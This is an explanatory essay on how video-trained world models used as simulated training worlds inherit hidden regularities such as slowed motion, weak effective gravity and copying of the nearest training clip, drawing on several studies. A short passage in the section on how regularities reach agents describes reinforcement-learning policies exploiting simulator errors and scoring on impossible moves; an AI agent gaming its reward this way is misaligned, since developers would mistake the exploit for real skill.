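# Hidden regularities that generated training worlds inherit from video

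## What a generated training world is and what it takes from video

A world model is a computer model that has learned from recordings to predict what an observer will see next, today usually as video. If the prediction also depends on what an agent does, so that a step to the left yields a different next picture from a step forward, researchers call the model action-conditioned. Such a model can serve as a simulator, producing the scene that follows from a starting picture and a series of actions. A generated training world is a simulated environment of this kind, where an agent practices or takes a test instead of using the real kitchen, road or game. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes.

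The term "world model" has other uses. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a computer vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, while a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) asks whether it helps an agent do its task. They find that the core function of a world model is to predict the next state from the current state and an action.

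Generated training worlds are attractive because real-world practice can be slow and laborious. Programs such as AlphaGo reached superhuman play in games where a trial takes almost no time or effort. A robot arm works in real time, and someone has to reset the objects after every attempt. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues that agents in fields like robotics should do most of their learning inside a world model and use the real world only sparingly, to collect data and check results.

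However, people choose what to film, and they slow footage down, cut it and discard much of it. A model trained on the result can learn those habits along with the physics, and it also makes mistakes of its own. A hidden regularity is a stable, undocumented pattern in a generated world that comes from the footage or the fitting of the model rather than from the world depicted.

### From footage to a trained agent

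Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the block-building game Minecraft, is a small-scale example of the whole process. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) started with 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, recorded at 20 frames per second along with the players' mouse and keyboard actions.

The first step is to compress each frame, because a frame of 640 by 360 pixels holds far more numbers than a predictor can easily handle. A network called the tokenizer learns to turn each frame into a much smaller code from which a decoder can rebuild the picture. Any detail the code omits is lost to all later stages. Dreamer 4's tokenizer learned this compression with up to 90 percent of the image patches hidden.

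A second network, the dynamics model, predicts the code of the next frame from the codes of earlier frames and the actions. During training, it learns to recover the clean code of a recorded frame from a noisy version. To generate a frame, it starts from pure noise, removes the noise in four passes, and adds the resulting frame to the history it uses to predict the next one. A sequence of observations predicted this way is called a rollout. Dreamer 4's history covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so the model has no access to older frames.

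An agent also needs a score, which a generated world doesn't supply. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained another part of the network to predict rewards for 20 tasks, using events logged in the recordings. In robotics, developers often have a vision-language model rate the generated video. In both cases the score comes from a learned model, which can be wrong.

The policy was trained last, and the agent never interacted with the game itself during training. The policy first learned to imitate the contractors, then practiced in rollouts that each started from a recorded moment. In each rollout, the policy chose the actions, the dynamics model generated the frames, and the reward model supplied the score. Reinforcement learning made actions that turned out better than expected more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated behavior.

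Afterwards, the agent played the real Minecraft for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. According to Hafner and colleagues, no earlier agent had found a diamond after learning from recorded data alone. So behavior learned in a generated world can carry over to the environment that world imitates. We can't tell from the success rates whether quirks of the generated world carried over too.

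The experiment also did not use internet video. Its footage came from contractors, and the developers propose pretraining on general web video as future work. One of their results suggests that this is feasible. When they supplied the action log for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, so that the model learned mostly from video without actions, it still reached 85 percent of the action accuracy of a model trained with the full log on one measure of image agreement, and 100 percent on another.

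### What training fits the model to

The learned object is a probability distribution:

p(next observation | past observations, action)

A generated training world assigns a probability to each possible next frame, given everything seen so far and the action just taken. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form that covers several steps and their rewards at once and doesn't require the predicted state to be a picture.

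Yang describes the training as maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model to make the recorded data as probable as possible. Dreamer 4 and many other video models minimize a denoising error instead, but they are still trained to match the recordings. With enough data and capacity, the best-fitting model reproduces how often things occur in the recordings.

An invented example makes the consequence plain. Suppose a robot's grasp of a wet glass succeeds six times in ten, and the laboratory keeps every success but only one failure in four. The collection then holds six successes for each failure, and the best-fitting model shows the grasp succeeding 86 percent of the time. Every clip is genuine. A model that predicted the true 60 percent would get a worse training score. In general,

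frequency in the recordings ∝ frequency in the world × chance that someone films and keeps the event,

and the fit sees only the product.

In *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish two processes that a recording combines. The world passes from one state to the next under its own dynamics, and a camera turns each state into a frame. The frame shows only what is in view, and compression and editing remove more information, so different states of the world can produce indistinguishable images. They count a recorded video as consistent with the world by construction, because real events produced it. That may be fair for a single clip, but a collection of clips can still misrepresent how often things happen, as the wet glass example shows.

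Dreamer 4's training guarded against this problem. Half of the training sequences were ordinary play, and half showed the player accomplishing one of the tasks. The policy imitated only the successful sequences, while the dynamics model learned only from the ordinary ones, "to avoid optimistic generations". The dynamics model also received no information about the agent's task, so only actions could directly influence its predictions. Otherwise, it might have learned that an agent looking for diamonds tends to find them.

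Hand-written simulators contain errors too. Their images differ from camera images, and their physics differs from real physics. Policies trained in them often do worse in reality, a loss roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. *BWM* (2026), which presents a learned simulator for robots, argues that learning appearance and dynamics from real recordings can narrow this gap.

If a programmer sets gravity to 8 meters per second squared instead of 9.8 in a hand-written simulator, the 8 appears in the code. In a video world model, gravity results from the joint effect of the model's parameters (1.6 billion of them in Dreamer 4's dynamics model), so the practical way to find its value is to generate falling objects and time them. This works for gravity because people know to check it, but it helps less with patterns that nobody has thought to measure.

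### Where hidden regularities come from

Some regularities come from the way people film and edit. A television replay may show a goal at a quarter of its real speed, and when someone uploads the replay as a separate clip, it may not be labeled as slow motion. A model that trains on enough of these clips learns from footage in which balls stay in the air too long, even though each frame is accurate.

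Other regularities come from what people choose to film and keep. For example, people post the basketball trick shot that went in and delete the forty that missed. The posted clip is accurate, including its timing, but the collection contains none of the misses. Dataset builders then discard uploaded clips they consider ugly, static or badly lit.

Finally, the model can add errors that appear in no clip. For example, a red mug might pass behind a cereal box and come out blue. Wu and colleagues point out that when an object changes identity while out of view, every pair of neighboring frames can look smooth, although no real course of events would produce the sequence. Dreamer 4 shows a milder example, in which items in the player's inventory sometimes change over time. A glitch is only noise unless it recurs under the same conditions, when it becomes a regularity because an agent can learn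 to rely on it.

A generated world also contains many patterns that no document states but that are correct. For example, cups fall when nobody holds them. In Minecraft, most blocks stay in mid-air after the block beneath them is removed, so a Minecraft world model that shows this has learned a true fact about its world. One way to separate such facts from hidden regularities is to consider what would stay the same if a second crew filmed the same world with different cameras, editing habits and ideas of what is worth keeping, and a model of a different design learned from their footage. Facts about the world should stay the same, but the slow replays and the unbroken run of trick shots would not, and the blue mug probably would not either.

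It can be hard to tell whether a generated world's behavior is a model error or a regularity inherited from video. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks inside several Minecraft world models. The person could complete 14 in Dreamer 4 and 5 in the larger version of Oasis, a rival model. In building tasks, after the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis filled in large structures that the player never built. Hafner and colleagues attribute this to Oasis modeling the game's mechanics poorly, which would make it a model error. But Oasis could also have learned it from the footage, since players who have just placed several blocks in a row are probably building something and tend to place more. Deciding between these explanations would require examining Oasis's training clips.

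### How a regularity reaches an agent

A flaw in a generated world matters once it changes what an agent does, and there are four routes by which it can.

- The policy adapts to a wrong constant. A robot that has learned to catch in a world where balls fall slowly will close its hand too late in a real one.
- The optimizer seeks out errors. Reinforcement learning favors whatever scores, so if the generated world rewards an impossible move, training pushes the policy toward that move. Researchers call this model exploitation.
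- A bad policy wins the comparison. Developers run several policies in the generated world and deploy the one with the highest score. If the world turns fumbled grasps into successes, a clumsy policy can come out on top, even if it never trained there.
- The action labels carry the flaw. Most internet video has no record of actions, so researchers infer a code for what changed between two frames, a latent action, and this code can pick up the movement of the camera instead of the agent's.

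These routes differ in how early anyone could notice the problem. A wrong constant is present from the start, in ordinary situations, so an audit (a test of the footage or the generated world before an agent trains in it) can in principle measure it. Errors that training leads a policy to exploit are harder to catch in advance, because that policy does not exist yet.

They also tend to occur where the training data hold few examples of the situation and action in question. Wu and colleagues explain that the generated experience follows the current policy, and errors compound along the paths that policy takes. They describe one system, World-VLA-Loop, that feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the world model because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits.

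### Who trains and tests agents this way

As of 2026, this is an active line of research, mostly in robotics and driving. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between using the learned simulator for reinforcement learning and using it to judge candidate behavior. Wang and colleagues list several systems that use learned worlds as training environments for vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They also report that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team has evaluated its policies in a simulator based on Veo, a video generator. *WoVR+* (2026) tests whether reinforcement learning entirely in imagined interaction can improve a robot policy, and its experiments include trials on real robots.

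Wu and colleagues describe OmniDreams, Nvidia's system for driving, which generates only what the car's sensors would register. A conventional simulator handles traffic and physics, so at least those rules stay readable. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates open-ended worlds to explore from a text prompt, and the company has also placed its agent SIMA 2 in them.

A robot world can be built on a model trained on ordinary video, even when every clip in the final training stage shows a robot. *BWM* reports that developers commonly continue training a general video generator on robot recordings, and its own method deliberately retains the generator's "general video priors". These priors are useful knowledge about how things look and move, but they could also carry editing habits from internet video into a robot's practice world. Whether a given habit survives the later training on robot data has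 to be measured separately.

The surveys qualify how well these worlds work. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) says the benefit of training in them depends on whether the simulator preserves the causal effects of the robot's actions. *DeltaWorld* (2026) says earlier work suggests that a world model used for testing can preserve the ranking of policies "to some extent". Wu and colleagues add that this agreement depends on which policies are tested, because a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that enters new states or benefits from an artifact.

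Wang and colleagues go further and argue that the model used to train a policy is not enough on its own to certify that policy, because training has optimized the policy against the same errors that the test would have to detect. A team that used one generated world for both training and testing could mistake an exploit of the model's errors for a skill.

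## Motion that runs too slowly

Every video file has a frame rate, such as 24 frames per second, which sets how fast a player shows the pictures. It doesn't determine how much time passed between pictures during filming. If someone films a one-second skateboard jump at 240 frames per second and saves it at 24, the jump lasts ten seconds on screen. A time-lapse can show a whole afternoon of clouds in the same ten seconds.

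Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse of Motion*, argue that web video mixes all these speeds, and that developers usually train on the mixture without labeling each clip's speed. The step from one frame to the next then has no fixed length in real time. They call the result chronometric hallucination, meaning motion that looks smooth but runs at an arbitrary speed. In two of their examples, the prompt didn't specify slow motion, but OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 rendered a hovering hawk-moth in extreme slow motion, and xAI's Grok Imagine showed a person dropping onto a bed much more slowly than gravity allows.

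To an agent, a slow clock looks like different physics. Suppose a video runs *s* times slower than reality. A ball that has fallen a distance ½gt² after *t* real seconds reaches that point after *s* × *t* seconds of video, so anyone who trusts the video's clock will calculate

apparent gravity = g / s².

Half-speed footage therefore has an apparent gravity of about 2.5 meters per second squared instead of 9.81, and a quarter-speed replay has about 0.6.

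### Estimating the true frame rate

The physical frame rate of a video is the number of frames per second at which its motion would match real time. If a clip has a physical frame rate of 36 but plays at 24, everything in it takes one and a half times as long as it should.

Gao and colleagues built a network, the Visual Chronometer, that estimates this number from the pictures alone. They needed training clips with a known true rate, so they collected high-speed research footage, raw broadcast sequences, driving recordings synchronized with other sensors, recordings of human movement, and some video of their own. An interpolation program added frames to bring each source to 240 per second. They could then make a clip at any lower rate. Keeping every tenth frame, for example, gives a clip with a true rate of 24. In some versions they averaged neighboring frames to imitate motion blur, or took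 different strips of a picture from slightly different moments, as many camera sensors do. This produced 465,535 clips at 18 frame rates. The network predicts the logarithm of the rate, so mistaking 12 for 24 counts as much as mistaking 30 for 60.

The researchers then tested it on 4,000 clips from sources outside its training data. The version for common frame rates, from 12 to 60 frames per second, was off by an average of 3.46 frames per second, or 9 percent. General vision-language models did far worse, and one output 30 frames per second for every clip.

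For the audit of video generators, Gao and colleagues wrote 100 text prompts. Each described something in motion, and none contained words such as "slow motion" or "time-lapse". They ran the prompts through 17 generator configurations and applied the Chronometer to overlapping windows of 32 frames. They reported three measures:

- the average gap between the estimated rate and the file's rate, in frames per second or as a percentage;
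- the variation between videos, which is the standard deviation of the estimates for whole videos divided by their mean;
- the variation within a video, which is the same ratio across the windows of one video, averaged over all videos.

| Generator | File's frame rate | Estimated physical frame rate | Average gap | Variation between videos | Variation within a video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 1.3B | 24 | 26.28 | 31% | 0.38 | 0.11 |
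| Seedance 1.0 Lite | 24 | 28.60 | 35% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Kling o3 | 24 | 30.04 | 38% | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Wan2.2 5B | 24 | 32.81 | 48% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 24 | 35.83 | 57% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| HunyuanVideo | 24 | 35.89 | 58% | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Sora 2 | 30 | 36.21 | 28% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| CogVideoX 5B | 24 | 38.26 | 75% | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| LTX-Video | 24 | 46.52 | 99% | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| InfinityStar (10 s) | 16 | 36.15 | 126% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

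All 17 configurations had an average physical frame rate above the file's rate, which means their motion was too slow on average. Errors in individual videos can be larger than these averages suggest. Wan2.1 1.3B's average is within 10 percent of its file's rate, but its typical gap is 31 percent because some of its videos run too fast and others too slow.

Relabeling all of LTX-Video's output with one new frame rate would probably leave many clips at the wrong speed. Gao and colleagues suggest that the output may only need a label of about 46.5 frames per second instead of 24. That would fix a constant error, but the estimated frame rate varies from video to video, with a standard deviation of a third of the mean.

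They also checked the estimates by having more than 15 people make 1,490 comparisons between original videos and versions replayed at the estimated rate. Videos with one corrected rate throughout got a preference score of 44.2 percent, videos with a separate correction for each segment got 36.9 percent, and the originals got 19.0 percent. These scores support the direction of the correction, although the participants were judging what looked natural and had no real event to compare it with.

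Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from the Chronometer in *Seeing Fast and Slow*, where they tested it on 111 online videos whose titles or descriptions gave the playback speed. Its typical error was a factor of about 3.3, compared with 1.6 for people who adjusted a slider until the motion looked right and 1.9 for the team's own estimator. This test was harder than the audit because it included extremely slow footage, and the Chronometer had trained on few high-speed recordings. Still, I trust the direction of the audit's result more than its exact figures.

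### Timing a falling ball

Falling objects can be used to check the speed of motion without a trained estimator, because the height of a fall determines how long it should take. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) rendered 75 scenes with a sports ball between 0.5 and 4 meters above the ground. They gave the first frame of each scene to six video generators, with a prompt asking for the ball to fall naturally and without air resistance. Each generator made four videos of every scene, each about two seconds long. A tracking program recorded the time *t* at which the ball reached the ground and stopped.

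An object that starts at rest and falls a height *h* under gravity *g* satisfies h = ½gt². Turned around, this gives the effective gravity of the generated scene:

g_eff = 2h / t².

The first three numeric columns below give the measured values in meters per second squared. The last two give the values after the researchers tried to correct each model's timing.

| Model | Mean | Median | Range | Median after one time correction | Range after one time correction |
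|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.30 | 0.23–14.18 | 7.24 | 1.40–69.96 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.01 | 0.24–10.31 | 7.19 | 1.81–76.04 |
| Hunyuan | 1.97 | 1.15 | 0.23–15.84 | 7.06 | 1.55–104.64 |
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 0.28–6.66 | 8.5 | 1.26–29.11 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.24 | 0.26–8.26 | 7.22 | 1.76–49.15 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.19 | 0.27–59.98 | 7.78 | 1.75–321.30 |

Gravity on the Moon is about 1.6. Five of the six models have a median below that.

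The paper states several times that larger models produce slower falls than smaller ones. Its figures support this for Cosmos, where the 14B model is slower by both mean and median. For Wan, a few extremely fast falls give the larger model the higher mean. Its median is lower by only 0.05, which is too little to support a rule about size. The introduction also gives 0.38 as the lowest effective gravity among the models, but that value comes from a trajectory-guided generator in a later comparison. The lowest mean among the six models is 1.51.

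Longer prompts did not help overall. Adding the drop height, the ball's diameter, the camera's position and the value of gravity raised Wan 5B's result from 1.81 to 2.06, but lowered Veo 3's from 2.27 to 1.63 and Cosmos 2B's from 1.85 to 1.25.

If each generator slowed all motion by the same factor, one number per generator would correct it. To test this, Thozhiyoor and colleagues used 30 of the scenes to work out how many times too long each model's falls lasted, then applied that factor to the other 45. Wan 5B's factor was 2.43. Dividing all its fall times by 2.43 multiplies its effective gravity by 2.43², or about 5.9, which brought the mean to 10.24 m/s², close to Earth's. However, the individual falls ranged from 1.76 to 49.15, and the middle half of them from 4.60 to 13.05. Nearly all the balls had fallen too slowly before the correction, but afterward some fell too slowly and others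 too fast.

The researchers also tried a separate factor for each scene, calculated from two of its runs and applied to the other two. They conclude that this didn't help much either, but Veo 3 looks like an exception. The middle half of its corrected falls lay between 8.60 and 11.10. This range is centered near the correct value partly because the factor is calculated using the right answer for each scene. The narrow spread is more informative, because it means that repeated runs from the same picture were wrong by nearly the same amount. Veo 3's error therefore depends more on the scene than on chance, and an agent could learn to rely on such an error.

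The audit and the ball drops both tested the 5B version of Wan2.2. The Chronometer estimated the model's physical frame rate at 32.81 frames per second against a file rate of 24, a slowdown of 1.37. By the formula above, that alone would reduce gravity to about 5.2 m/s² (my arithmetic), yet the balls accelerated at a mean of 1.81 m/s². The comparison is rough because the prompts and inputs differed, but it suggests that falling balls are slowed more than this model's motion in general.

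### Two balls in one picture

All these gravity values could be wrong, because a picture of a ball above a floor doesn't show how many meters up the ball is. A model might treat a 2-meter drop as a 10-meter one. *WorldBench* (2026) deals with this by placing a ruler in its free-fall scenes. Thozhiyoor and colleagues used a test that needs no units.

They rendered 50 scenes with two identical balls at different heights, *h₁* and *h₂*, side by side and equally far from the camera. Both balls start to fall at the same moment. If the same gravity acts on both, then

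h₁ = ½gt₁² and h₂ = ½gt₂².

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the ½ and the *g*:

t₁² / t₂² = h₁ / h₂.

The units cancel as well. If the model's "meter" is the wrong length, both heights change by the same factor, and if its clock runs slow, both times do, so the ratios on both sides stay the same. The camera's focal length affects both balls equally because they are at the same distance. So a model with the Moon's gravity, a wrong scale and a slow clock would still pass.

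If two balls start falling together from 1 meter and 4 meters, the higher one should take twice as long to land, and it should have fallen exactly 1 meter when the lower one hits the floor.

The generators failed this test. The researchers timed how long the upper ball took to cover the distance the lower ball had fallen, and subtracted the lower ball's time. The difference should be zero, but the upper ball lagged by an average of 6.71 frames for Veo 3, 4.03 for Cosmos 14B and 2.22 for Wan 14B. For the two smaller models, it ran ahead by an average of 2.77 frames for Cosmos 2B and 4.22 for Wan 5B. At 24 frames per second, Veo 3's average lag is more than a quarter of a second. Individual scenes were off by much more, ranging from 42 frames ahead to 28 frames behind for Veo 3.

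This rules out a wrong frame rate, a misjudged scale, or weak gravity that acts equally on everything as the full explanation. A clip that changes speed halfway through, as many sports replays do, can't explain the lag either, because two balls released together should fall equally far in every frame at any playback speed. However, the generated balls could have the same acceleration and still arrive at different times if they start to fall at different moments.

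### A slow fall or a late one

The start of the fall matters a great deal. For *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026) filmed 62 real drops of a ball, a cube and a spinning top. They gave six models the footage up to the instant of release, except that the two models that accept a single picture got only the last frame. They then marked by hand when each generated object left its position and when it landed.

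In Veo 3.1's videos, the object began to fall after a median of 0.94 seconds, and in Runway Gen-4.5's after 1.73 seconds, when it should have fallen immediately. Once it began, the fall lasted a median of 0.21 seconds for Veo and 0.25 for Runway, close to the 0.20 seconds for the real objects.

This casts some doubt on the very low effective gravities in the ball drops. Thozhiyoor and colleagues describe how they detected the landing, but they don't describe detecting the release separately. If a ball hovers for a while and then falls normally, and t includes the hover, the formula 2h/t² gives too low a value for gravity.

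Late release can't fully explain the slow falls, though. Arriaga Santana and colleagues also fitted an acceleration to the path of each falling object, and the averages were too low: 8.09 for Cosmos 3, 5.35 for Runway, 4.47 for Veo and 3.36 for PhyWorld. An object that slides down at almost constant speed can land on time with hardly any acceleration. These fits are uncertain because the real drops were only about 20 centimeters high, which gives about five frames of falling at 24 frames per second. The spread of the fitted values was about as large as the averages or larger.

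The researchers point out that a single starting frame may also have caused part of the delay, since it can't show that the object has just come loose. Cosmos 3 and PhyWorld, which received 0.55 seconds of video, released the object sooner, after 0.23 and 0.22 seconds, with falls lasting 0.29 and 0.25 seconds. But they released it in only a third of the clips, and in the rest it mostly stayed where it was. These two models are the closer comparison for generated training worlds, where an agent acts within a running video.

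A pendulum distinguishes motion that runs slowly from motion that starts late better than a drop does, because its period is the time of one full swing and excludes any wait before the first. In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded a real pendulum with motion-capture cameras and had six models continue from its starting picture. The real period was 1.06 seconds. The closest generated period was 1.83 seconds, from Wan 2.7, and Genie 3's was 1.90, so a late release can't explain the slowness. In the same benchmark, the fitted acceleration of a falling rubber ball was 1.84 at best, from Seedance 2.0. For all the other model settings it was between −0.05 and 0.45, meaning the balls barely accelerated. Adding a prompt that listed physical errors to avoid improved some results and worsened others.

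### What a slow world would teach a robot

None of these studies trained an agent, so the effect on a policy has to be estimated. Suppose a robot learns to catch a ball dropped from 2 meters in a world with Wan 5B's mean effective gravity. As arithmetic, with t = √(2h/g):

- on Earth, the fall takes √(4 / 9.81) = 0.64 seconds;
- in the generated world, it takes √(4 / 1.81) = 1.49 seconds.

A policy that learned to close its hand 1.49 seconds after the ball's release would act about 0.85 seconds late in reality. By the time the real ball landed, the generated one would have fallen only 37 centimeters.

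The example assumes that the policy times its grasp from the release. A policy that watches the ball and closes its hand when the ball is near may do better, although it could still have learned to move its arm too slowly. If the error is instead a delay, so that the generated ball hovers for 0.85 seconds and then falls normally, a policy that waits for the first downward movement will have learned the right timing.

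Unlike the makers of general video generators, robot developers usually have recordings with a log of commands, which ties each frame to a real duration. Further training on these recordings could correct the speed of whatever they show. However, a collection of careful grasps may contain few objects in free fall, so the original generator's errors could remain for falling objects. The robot's arm would then move at the correct speed while a dropped cup fell too slowly. Playing the video faster wouldn't help, because that would speed up the arm as well.

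There is some evidence that objects fall too slowly in a world model built for robots. For *MiraBench* (2026), annotators rated 90 clips from DreamDojo-14B in which a bottle, fruit or vegetable falls freely. They marked 54 of them (60 percent) as floating or lacking acceleration, and gave none the top grade. The annotators judged by eye and did not time the falls, and their ratings don't show whether the fault came from web footage, robot recordings or the fitting of the model.

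### Is slow footage the cause?

Gao and colleagues attribute the problem to mixed playback speeds, but they did not test this. Thozhiyoor and colleagues offer the same explanation as the first of four hypotheses. Their second is that video models compress time, merging neighboring frames into shorter codes, which may smooth out acceleration. The third is that training rewards good-looking frames, and a slow fall looks plausible. The fourth is that models learn to move from one typical state to the next, such as from "ball in the air" to "ball lower down", without learning the continuous motion between them. Neither team examined the clips its generators were trained on.

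In *Seeing Fast and Slow*, by contrast, Wu and colleagues describe large public collections such as WebVid-10M and Panda-70M as mainly standard-speed video, and argue that models never learn about speed because they see only one. Even when they searched for clips using terms like "slow motion" and "high-speed camera", they needed another round of filtering to keep normal-speed footage from dominating the results. The two teams agree that models don't receive speed labels but disagree about how much slow footage there is. Neither reports how much any generator's training set contains.

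The effect is so large that slow-motion footage is hard to accept as the only cause. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its footage should generate slow drops about as often as they appear there. In the ball test, three quarters of Wan 5B's falls had an effective gravity below 2.41, which corresponds to half speed or slower. If playback speed were the whole cause, at least three quarters of the relevant training clips would have to be that slow. This is possible if people film dropped balls in slow motion far more often than walking or driving, but not if slow clips are a small minority across all subjects. Developers' choices about which footage to keep, which a later section examines for Nvidia's Cosmos, could also change the proportion.

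The two-ball result suggests that the model introduced the error. Playing a real clip too slowly slows both balls equally, so even a set of clips with different playback speeds would contain no scenes in which one ball falls under weaker gravity than the other. Unless the balls started at different times, the error arose in fitting the model.

Wu and colleagues showed that the speed of the footage can control the speed of the output. They first built SloMo-44K, a collection of 44,632 slow-motion clips, using two clues to recover missing speed information. The first is pitch, which drops when an editor slows a clip with its original sound, marking where the speed changes. The second is that if a program plays a clip *k* times faster, a good speed estimate should also rise by a factor of *k*. This let the researchers train an estimator on clips of unknown speed and then calibrate it with a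 few clips of known speed.

The researchers used these labels for speed-conditioned generation, in which the user specifies the playback speed along with the picture and the prompt. They divided speeds from one hundredth of normal to normal into ten levels and fed the level into the video generator Wan2.1 during further training. Afterwards, the amount of movement between frames followed the requested level. The original Wan2.1 barely responded to phrases such as "ultra slow-motion".

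So a generator can learn playback speed from its footage and keep different speeds separate if it is given speed labels. The experiment didn't test whether unlabeled slow clips cause the slow default, and the researchers didn't time falling objects at the normal-speed setting. A direct test would be to train the same generator with and without the slow clips, then compare how fast dropped balls fall.

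### Repairs and their limits

A small amount of correctly timed footage reduces the error considerably, whatever its cause. Thozhiyoor and colleagues rendered 100 clips of single balls falling at the right speed and used them to train an adapter. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The one for Wan 5B has 80 million parameters and took about six hours to train on two graphics processors. It raised the model's mean effective gravity from 1.81 to 6.43, with a median of 6.38. A similar adapter raised Wan 14B's effective gravity from 2.18 to 5.51.

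The training clips showed only one ball at a time, but the two-ball error also shrank. Wan 5B's average went from 4.22 frames ahead to 0.95 ahead, and Wan 14B's from 2.22 frames behind to 0.14 behind. Cubes sliding down slopes also moved more realistically in 12 test scenes. On 361 real videos of falling objects, the adapted model's average position error relative to the recorded paths fell from 0.148 to 0.127. Retraining all of Wan 5B's weights on the same 100 clips, followed by reward-based training, reached only 4.07 on the ball test but did slightly better on the real videos. However, the researchers ran that comparison at lower resolution to save computing time.

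Thozhiyoor and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already contained the right physics but gave it too little weight. The model could also have learned a new behavior from 100 similar examples. The next section looks at how to tell a learned law from stored examples.

The repair is partial, since an effective gravity of 6.43 is 65 percent of Earth's, and values for individual falls still ranged from 1.24 to 16.64. In the catching example, the 2-meter fall would now take 0.79 seconds, so the robot would be 0.15 seconds late instead of 0.85. Doubling the adapter's size brought no improvement. The training and test scenes had different backgrounds but came from the same rendering set-up. The researchers left out bounces and did not test thrown objects, collisions, friction or an action-conditioned model, so it is unknown whether such an adapter would change how a robot responds to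 its commands.

Labels are another option, as with playback speed. *PhysEditWorld* (2026) trained Wan2.2 5B further on footage labeled with the strength of gravity. Before this training, the requested gravity had no effect and the scene hardly moved. Afterwards, a measure of acceleration rose with the requested gravity, which was set to 0.25, 0.75 and 10 times Earth's. This result comes from one representative scene, and correct order is a much weaker requirement than correct values.

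An audit that drops virtual balls should time the release and the landing separately, because the total time alone doesn't distinguish a slow fall from one that starts late. Checking the footage is harder. Wu and colleagues' annotators needed about 40 seconds to judge the speed of each video, or roughly 11,000 hours for a million clips. Automatic estimators still make large errors on slow-motion footage, which is what a developer would most want to find.

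## Copying the closest training clip instead of a physical law

Testing the video model on scenes that resemble the gravity adapter's training clips can't show whether the adapter taught it a better physical law or only gave it new examples to imitate, because both explanations predict the same motion. Unfamiliar scenes can distinguish them, because the model would have no suitable example to copy but could still apply a law it had learned.

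A model can match its training data almost perfectly without containing the rule that produced the data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Two players drop disks into a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until every column is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because full columns are rare. Anyone who judged the program by its share of legal moves would conclude that it had learned the rules.

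### Training on a known law

Nobody can say exactly which cases a model trained on internet video has seen. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by making their own footage with a two-dimensional physics simulator. They rendered three kinds of scene: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball launched sideways and falling in an arc. For each, they made sets of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips and trained video generators of 22.5 to 310 million parameters from scratch, except for the network that compresses the frames, which was pretrained.

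Each generator received the first three frames of a clip, which is enough to work out the balls' speeds, and produced the rest. The experiment involved no actions and no agent. A program then tracked the balls and calculated

error = average of |generated velocity − true velocity| over all balls and frames.

For test clips within the training range of speeds and sizes, the largest model trained on the most data had an error of 0.012 on the constant-speed ball. The tracking program's error on the simulator's videos was 0.010, so the model could hardly have done better. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. As the training set grew a hundredfold, a mid-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. A larger model with 456 million parameters did no better.

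The models did more than replay clips, however. Kang and colleagues trained one on balls moving at speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4, then tested it on speeds in between. The generated balls drifted toward the slow or the fast speeds, which breaks the law of inertia. When the researchers narrowed the gap, the model got most of the missing speeds right. In collisions, it did well on combinations of speeds that the training data surrounded, but badly on combinations outside that range.

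New combinations of familiar objects were a middle case. These scenes contained a red ball and four of eight object types, such as bars and jars, which fell and hit each other. The researchers kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People judged 67 percent of the test videos physically abnormal when the 456-million-parameter model had trained on 6 combinations, 18 percent when it had trained on 30, and 10 percent with 60. For combinations in its training set, they judged 2 or 3 percent of the videos abnormal.

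### How a blue ball becomes a square

In one test that shows the copying directly, Kang and colleagues trained a model on red balls and blue squares moving at constant speed, with the same range of sizes and speeds for both. Then they gave it three frames of a blue ball. The training set had no blue balls, but its blue squares matched the ball's color and its red balls matched the shape.

The blue ball turned into a blue square as soon as the given frames ended, and red squares turned into red balls. A model that had learned inertia would have kept the blue ball moving as it was. The researchers ran 1,400 such tests and found no exception.

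They set other pairs of properties against each other in the same way and arrived at an order:

color > size > velocity > shape.

When two of an object's properties match different training clips, the model keeps the property further left in the ranking and changes the other. In the tests of color against size, all 202 objects kept their color and changed size. Color also takes priority over velocity, so a slow ball speeds up if its color appeared only on fast balls in training.

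A robot's training world could contain the same kind of link. Suppose that in a warehouse's recordings the blue crates are always empty and slide easily, while the gray ones are full. A world model that matches by color would make a full blue crate slide as far as an empty one, and a policy trained there could learn to push even full blue crates gently. Kang and colleagues didn't test this, since they didn't train a policy.

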